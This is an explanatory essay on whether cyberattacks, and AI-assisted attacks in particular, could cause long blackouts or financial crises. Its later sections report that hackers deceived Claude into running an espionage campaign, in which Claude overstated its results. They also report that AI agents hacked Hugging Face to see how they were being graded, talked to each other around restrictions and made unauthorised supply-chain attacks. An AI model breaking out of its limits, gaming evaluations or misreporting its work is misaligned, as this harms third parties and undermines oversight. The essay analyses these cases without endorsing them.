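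Bombs may explain the longer outages, and perhaps all of them. Brumfield (*The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan*) cites experts who saw evidence of physical damage at three or more substations and thought it enough to account for the blackout. Airwars (2026), which records harm from military action, quotes the state electricity company as saying the attack had "severely damaged" two of the substations. *Layered Ambiguity*, from the British defence institute RUSI, notes that Venezuela's infrastructure was already precarious. Caracas is therefore weak evidence for what hackers alone could do to a well-maintained grid.

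*Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (Zorz, 2026) reports that suspected Iranian hackers kept a British power plant offline for four days in July 2026. The energy minister described the plant as a "small-scale energy generator", and its loss had no noticeable effect on the national supply. Officials said the wider grid was never in danger, according to ynet Global's *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days in unprecedented cyberattack* (2026). The hackers' method is not public. Four days is much longer than the few hours of disruption in Ukraine, but a national grid can easily do without one small plant.

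Not every suspected cyberattack turns out to be one. When parts of Israel lost power for about 20 minutes on 26 November 2026, the electricity company blamed a short circuit, according to Cedar News' *Power Restored in Israel After Short Circuit Triggers 20-Minute Outages* (2026). The next day, Industrial Cyber Brief's *Reports claim cyberattack caused blackouts across Israeli cities* (2026) relayed a claim that hackers were responsible but said nobody had confirmed it. Lindsay recalls that people also blamed hackers for blackouts in Brazil in 2007 and 2009, though sooty insulators were a simpler explanation for the 2007 blackout.

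### A blackout for 93 million people

The hungry cities Barrat describes would require a far larger attack. *Business Blackout* (2015), a report by the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, sets out a scenario for one. Malware hides in the control rooms of power stations in the north-eastern United States, then takes control of 50 generators and makes them burn out. The attack cuts power to 93 million people in fifteen states and Washington, DC. Some areas get electricity back within 24 hours, while others wait for weeks. The attack costs the American economy $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the worst version. The report called the scenario improbable but technologically possible, and meant it to help insurers prepare for an extreme loss rather than as a forecast.

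Even if each Ukrainian customer in 2015 was a household of three, the Lloyd's scenario affects more than a hundred times as many people. The greater difference is in duration. Ukraine's engineers could restore power in hours because their equipment still worked, but the generators in the Lloyd's scenario are ruined. Scientific American described a similar U.S. exercise in which imaginary hackers destroyed half a dozen voltage-control devices and left a western state without power for several weeks.

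Engineers have several reasons to think this would be hard. Power companies use different equipment and configurations, so an attacker has to study many sites. Grid operators keep spare capacity because generators and lines often fail, and storms give repair crews regular practice. *Hacking the Lights Out*, the article that describes the exercise, itself says that a coordinated attack would probably take a lot of time and effort. Dragos analysed Industroyer in 2017 and judged that attackers could use the malware at several sites at once, but that the outages would last hours or perhaps a few days.

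The main disagreement is about whether hackers can repeat Aurora on a real grid. A 2019 Dragos paper called an Aurora-like result "either extremely difficult, or outright impossible" to achieve by direct manipulation. Weiss thinks this is complacent. He argues that the hackers who opened Ukraine's breakers in 2015 could also have reclosed them at the wrong moment, causing damage that would have meant very long outages. Slowik found that the same Russian hackers went after protective equipment a year later, which supports Weiss on intent, but they failed. The Lloyd's scenario depends on hackers destroying 50 large generators, and no hostile cyberattack on a grid is known to have destroyed any.

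Perhaps attackers have been holding back. Jason Healey, a cyber conflict specialist whom Aanonsen quotes, argued in 2022 that states had not been "willing to play for higher stakes" but might become so. There is some evidence of such restraint. According to Fortune, a Chinese campaign called Volt Typhoon, exposed in 2023, got into American infrastructure and lay dormant, ready to disrupt power and communications in a crisis. The record of past blackouts can't show how much damage that access would allow.

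The war in Ukraine is a good test of Healey's idea, though, and so far the evidence is against it. Since 2022 Russia has had strong reasons to black out the country and plenty of experience with its grid. Russian hackers caused an outage in October 2022, according to the security company Mandiant, but it coincided with a wave of missile strikes. Missiles and drones have done nearly all the serious damage to Ukraine's power supply. Step 4 has happened only on a small scale, and the version in which trucks stop and people starve is still hypothetical.

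### The Bangladesh Bank theft

The closest thing to a major attack on the financial system was the theft from Bangladesh's central bank in February 2016. Hackers who had broken into the bank's computers sent 35 payment orders, requesting a total of $951 million, to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where the bank kept an account. They sent the orders through SWIFT, the messaging network banks use to tell each other to move money. Their malware also interfered with the printer that produced a paper record of each transfer, which delayed discovery. American prosecutors later charged a North Korean programmer over this theft and WannaCry.

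Five of the orders went through, for a total of $101 million. A bank along the route stopped $20 million bound for Sri Lanka when it asked about the hackers' misspelling of "Foundation" as "Fandation." The other $81 million reached the Philippines, where most of it disappeared through casinos. The New York Fed held the remaining 30 orders, worth $850 million, for review, partly by luck, because the Philippine bank branch was on Jupiter Street and "Jupiter" was also in the name of a shipping company under sanctions against Iran.

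That is a frighteningly weak defence for nearly a billion dollars, and it supports Barrat's claim that finance is vulnerable. But the full amount would have been less than 4 percent of Bangladesh's foreign reserves, which were about $28 billion. The thieves also needed the world's banks to keep working long enough to deliver the money.

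## Has AI made cyberattacks more dangerous, as he predicted?

Barrat told Mountain Beltway in 2017 that "intelligent malware is on its way", but he did not say what it would do. Step 5 of his argument holds only if AI either lets an attack adapt to whatever it finds or puts such attacks within reach of people with less skill and money. By the end of 2026 AI had done some of both, but mostly in break-ins and spying, and no AI-run attack is publicly known to have destroyed machinery.

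### Malware that consults a language model

The first examples came eight years after the interview. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described five kinds of malware with AI features, three of which attackers had already used in real operations. One of them, PROMPTSTEAL, stole documents and system information from computers in Ukraine. It used a language model on the internet to generate some of its commands, then ran whatever came back. Google had not seen malware do this in a live operation before. Barrat also correctly expected the military to develop some of the intelligent malware. PROMPTSTEAL came from APT28, a group that Western governments consider part of Russian military intelligence.

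The developer of a second program, PROMPTFLUX, wanted Google's Gemini model to keep rewriting the program's code so that antivirus software would not recognise it. But the developer had switched off the rewriting function, apparently because it was unfinished, and Google saw no sign that the program could break into a device or a network.

PROMPTSTEAL wasn't very intelligent either. It used an online model to generate short commands that its author could easily have written. Relying on an online model would also have been a serious handicap at a plant like Natanz, where the control computers had no internet connection. A model small enough to include in the malware would solve this problem, but none of the programs Google described had one.

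Google Threat Intelligence Group's follow-up, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), reported that attackers were mainly using AI to work faster. In the last quarter of 2025, they used it to research targets, deceive people and write malware.

### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

A bigger change came from AI agents, AI models that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, detected hackers using Claude to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers had deceived Claude about the purpose of the work. They targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies,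 and broke into a handful.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked on a break-in for one to four hours, while the human operators spent two to ten minutes on it. Sorting through a stolen database took Claude two to six hours and the operators no more than twenty minutes. People still chose the targets and decided when to move from studying a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords, and which data to take.

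Claude made mistakes that hindered the hackers, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries. The hackers had to check its results, which Anthropic regards as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Such errors would probably matter more in sabotage than in spying, because a spy can try another password, but a wrong command sent to a turbine may reveal the attack without breaking anything.

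Some security specialists doubted the 80 to 90 percent figure, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. Outsiders cannot check it because the evidence is in Anthropic's own records. The figure also covers only tactical work, not choosing the targets or building the system that gave Claude its tasks.

Even if the true share was half as large, AI saved the hackers a great deal of labour. But it helped them break into systems, which attackers could already do with other people's tools, as WannaCry's makers had. The hackers mostly used standard, freely available security software and little new malware. Stuxnet's makers had to learn how to break one particular machine, and Anthropic reported nothing to suggest that the hackers asked Claude to do anything like that.

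### The rise in attacks in 2026

A year later, the use of AI agents had spread beyond well-funded states. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The attackers were using programs that security specialists had developed to test their clients' defences by setting AI agents to work on a network. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency found the programs worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people did, and were cheap to run on a large scale.

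The NCSC also gave reasons not to panic. None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, and the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The attacks were easy to detect, though the agency warned that future versions might be harder to detect. Ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks. Faisal (2026) reported in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold for later.

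The agency's message had changed quickly. On 3 November, officials said that experts had not yet seen a rise in the number of flaws attackers exploited to match the surge in the number discovered, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Three weeks later, the NCSC said the rise in AI-assisted attacks had begun in September. Both statements can be true if attackers were mainly using AI to exploit old weaknesses more often.

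Artex was the tool that most worried officials. Its developers released it openly in July 2026 for security testing, and ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) recounts that attackers were misusing it within weeks. The code-sharing site GitHub removed it on 8 October. By 24 November, a count of Artex control pages visible on the internet had reached 8,427, of which 7,596 had first appeared after the removal. Some of these pages belong to researchers and legitimate testers rather than attackers. Barrat argued that the makers of a tool cannot keep it to themselves, and the count still supports him much better than the story about Stuxnet on the black market does. The FBI says that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, and attackers reportedly used it to break into the European Commission's systems in October.

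On 5 December the FBI issued a broader warning that campaigns using AI had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. Critical infrastructure means the systems a society cannot do without for long, such as electricity, water and banking, but the FBI also includes government and law enforcement. The bureau called the campaigns "SI-enabled", with "SI" standing for "super intelligence". Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, explains that the president ordered federal agencies to use this term instead of "artificial intelligence". The term does not refer to superintelligence in Barrat's sense.

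People were still choosing the targets and supervising the attacks, as they had in the Chinese campaign. The FBI did not name any victims or say how many attacks had occurred. CISA, the American agency that protects federal networks, said only that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, some on critical infrastructure organisations.

### Electricity and banking

None of this amounts to the long power cut in step 4, and no one has publicly linked a blackout to an AI-run attack. The hackers who kept a British power plant offline for four days in July may have used AI, but their method is still secret. In the United States, outages in the autumn affected Microsoft services and several federal agencies. Skinner reports that officials blamed most of them on technical faults, though the Department of Agriculture reported a cybersecurity incident.

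NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) predicts AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years and says that years of "tech on the cheap" have left organisations exposed. Woollacott's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* (2026) reports that the agency wants infrastructure companies to invest much more in security. The prediction could come true without anyone losing power, because an attack on infrastructure could be anything from stealing a customer list to wrecking a generator.

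The most detailed official warning about finance comes from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors global financial stability. In a May 2026 post reproduced in DebateUS's *AI Daily*, the IMF's Tobias Adrian, Tamas Gaidosch and Rangachary Ravikumar wrote that extreme losses from a cyberattack could leave financial firms short of funding, raise doubts about their solvency and disrupt wider markets. They also worried that financial firms rely on shared digital systems. If one failed, many banks might be unable to make payments at the same time, and depositors and lenders might withdraw their money even if none had been stolen.

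This is a more plausible route to a financial crisis than either earlier case. The Flash Crash lasted half an hour, and the Bangladesh Bank thieves needed other banks to keep working. But the IMF was describing a possibility. Anthropic mentioned technology companies and government agencies among the organisations the Chinese group broke into, but no bank.

Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, warned in late 2026 that advances in AI could also threaten existing encryption standards, which protect online payments. Large technology companies have since urged organisations to adopt stronger protection sooner.

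### Tests on simulated networks

There is no AI attack on a power station to study, so the best evidence about what AI could do there comes from tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated networks called cyber ranges and gives an AI agent a goal inside them, such as finding a protected piece of data. The agent has to work out the steps itself.

One range, The Last Ones, imitates the network of a small, weakly defended company and takes 32 steps to complete. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later completed it in two of ten attempts.

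Cooling Tower is more relevant to Barrat because it simulates an industrial control system. At first no model, including GPT-5.5, could complete it, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* reports that in AISI's 13 May update, a version of Claude Mythos completed it in about three of ten attempts.

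Three successes in ten would be impressive if the attacker could keep trying unnoticed, but poor if the first attempt had to work. The simulation also can't show whether an AI could break a real turbine before the protection equipment reacted. Stuxnet's makers reportedly practised on real centrifuges at Dimona. AI might greatly reduce the time needed to study a plant's controllers, but attackers would probably still want a similar machine to test their work on.

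The newest range, Zero Energy, simulates the computers of a company that does sensitive commercial research, according to AFP's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). It has stronger defences than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with cyberattacks, so the public could not simply repeat the result.

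Progress has also been quick by AISI's other measures. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* cites a February 2026 estimate that the length of security tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow almost sixfold in a year.

In response to the Zero Energy result, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told all organisations to reconsider their risks. This is consistent with the agency's statement a week earlier, in November, that AI gave attackers no new capability. That statement was about real-world attackers, many of whom used cheap open models, while AISI had tested two of the most capable models in existence. The November statement will remain reassuring only until attackers can get models as good as the ones AISI tested.

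### Finding flaws and fixing them

Defenders can use the same AI skills to find flaws before attackers do. According to Martin, NCSC head Richard Horne said in November that AI was helping people find and fix vulnerabilities faster than ever. Large technology companies were fixing hundreds of them in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand in October.

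Users then have to install the repairs. WannaCry did its damage two months after Microsoft released a fix. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, has told organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'*. Installing them will be particularly hard for power stations and factories, which may have to stop equipment to update the computers that control it.

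Defenders can also use AI to look for mistakes in how they have set up their own systems. AISI spent two weeks doing this with several models on a test copy of its research platform, and found and fixed several real problems. Even so, David Chismon of the NCSC expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because no one can yet rely on AI systems that defend a network by themselves.

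### AI acting outside its instructions

In all the attacks described so far, people intended the harm and chose the victims. Barrat also warned of AI that attacks systems in pursuit of its own goals. This was hypothetical in 2013, but in 2026 several AI developers and testers reported agents that had broken into real systems without permission.

In the best-known incident, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how the evaluation was grading them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) list other cases in which OpenAI's agents used an old wiki to communicate with each other despite restrictions, or attacked a software repository.

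AISI had an incident of its own while comparing two cyber ranges in an exercise of seven models and 122 runs. CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more 'unsanctioned' model hacks* quotes the institute's description of "sustained, potentially harmful activity directed at real people". In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks reach victims through software they trust, as NotPetya did.

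The Hugging Face incident resembles Omohundro's chess robot, which breaks into other computers because doing so helps it win. OpenAI had given the agents a task, but no one had told them to attack Hugging Face, which is an important difference from Stuxnet and the Chinese campaign. However, the agents were trying to do well in a test. Omohundro's theory predicts that a sufficiently intelligent system would try to survive and to gather resources for the long term, and nothing in these accounts shows the agents doing either.

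Experts disagree about how much to conclude from such incidents. Many AI safety researchers see a crisis of alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Kapoor and Narayanan place their view between those of the AI safety and cybersecurity communities.

Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI and now teaches at Stanford, is much more dismissive. In an October interview with Lehmann (2026), *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, he called the public debate "a real clown show" and the idea of AI systems coming alive, realising that people exploit them and wiping out humanity "complete and absolute nonsense". He wants people to focus on obvious, near-term risks, including cybersecurity. He compares chatbots to a dog that can bark but can't bite, but regards agents, in Lehmann's summary, as "another matter".

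Kaplan's objection works against films in which machines resent their owners, but not against Omohundro's argument. Omohundro's chess robot has no feelings about people, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need to be alive or angry to do it.
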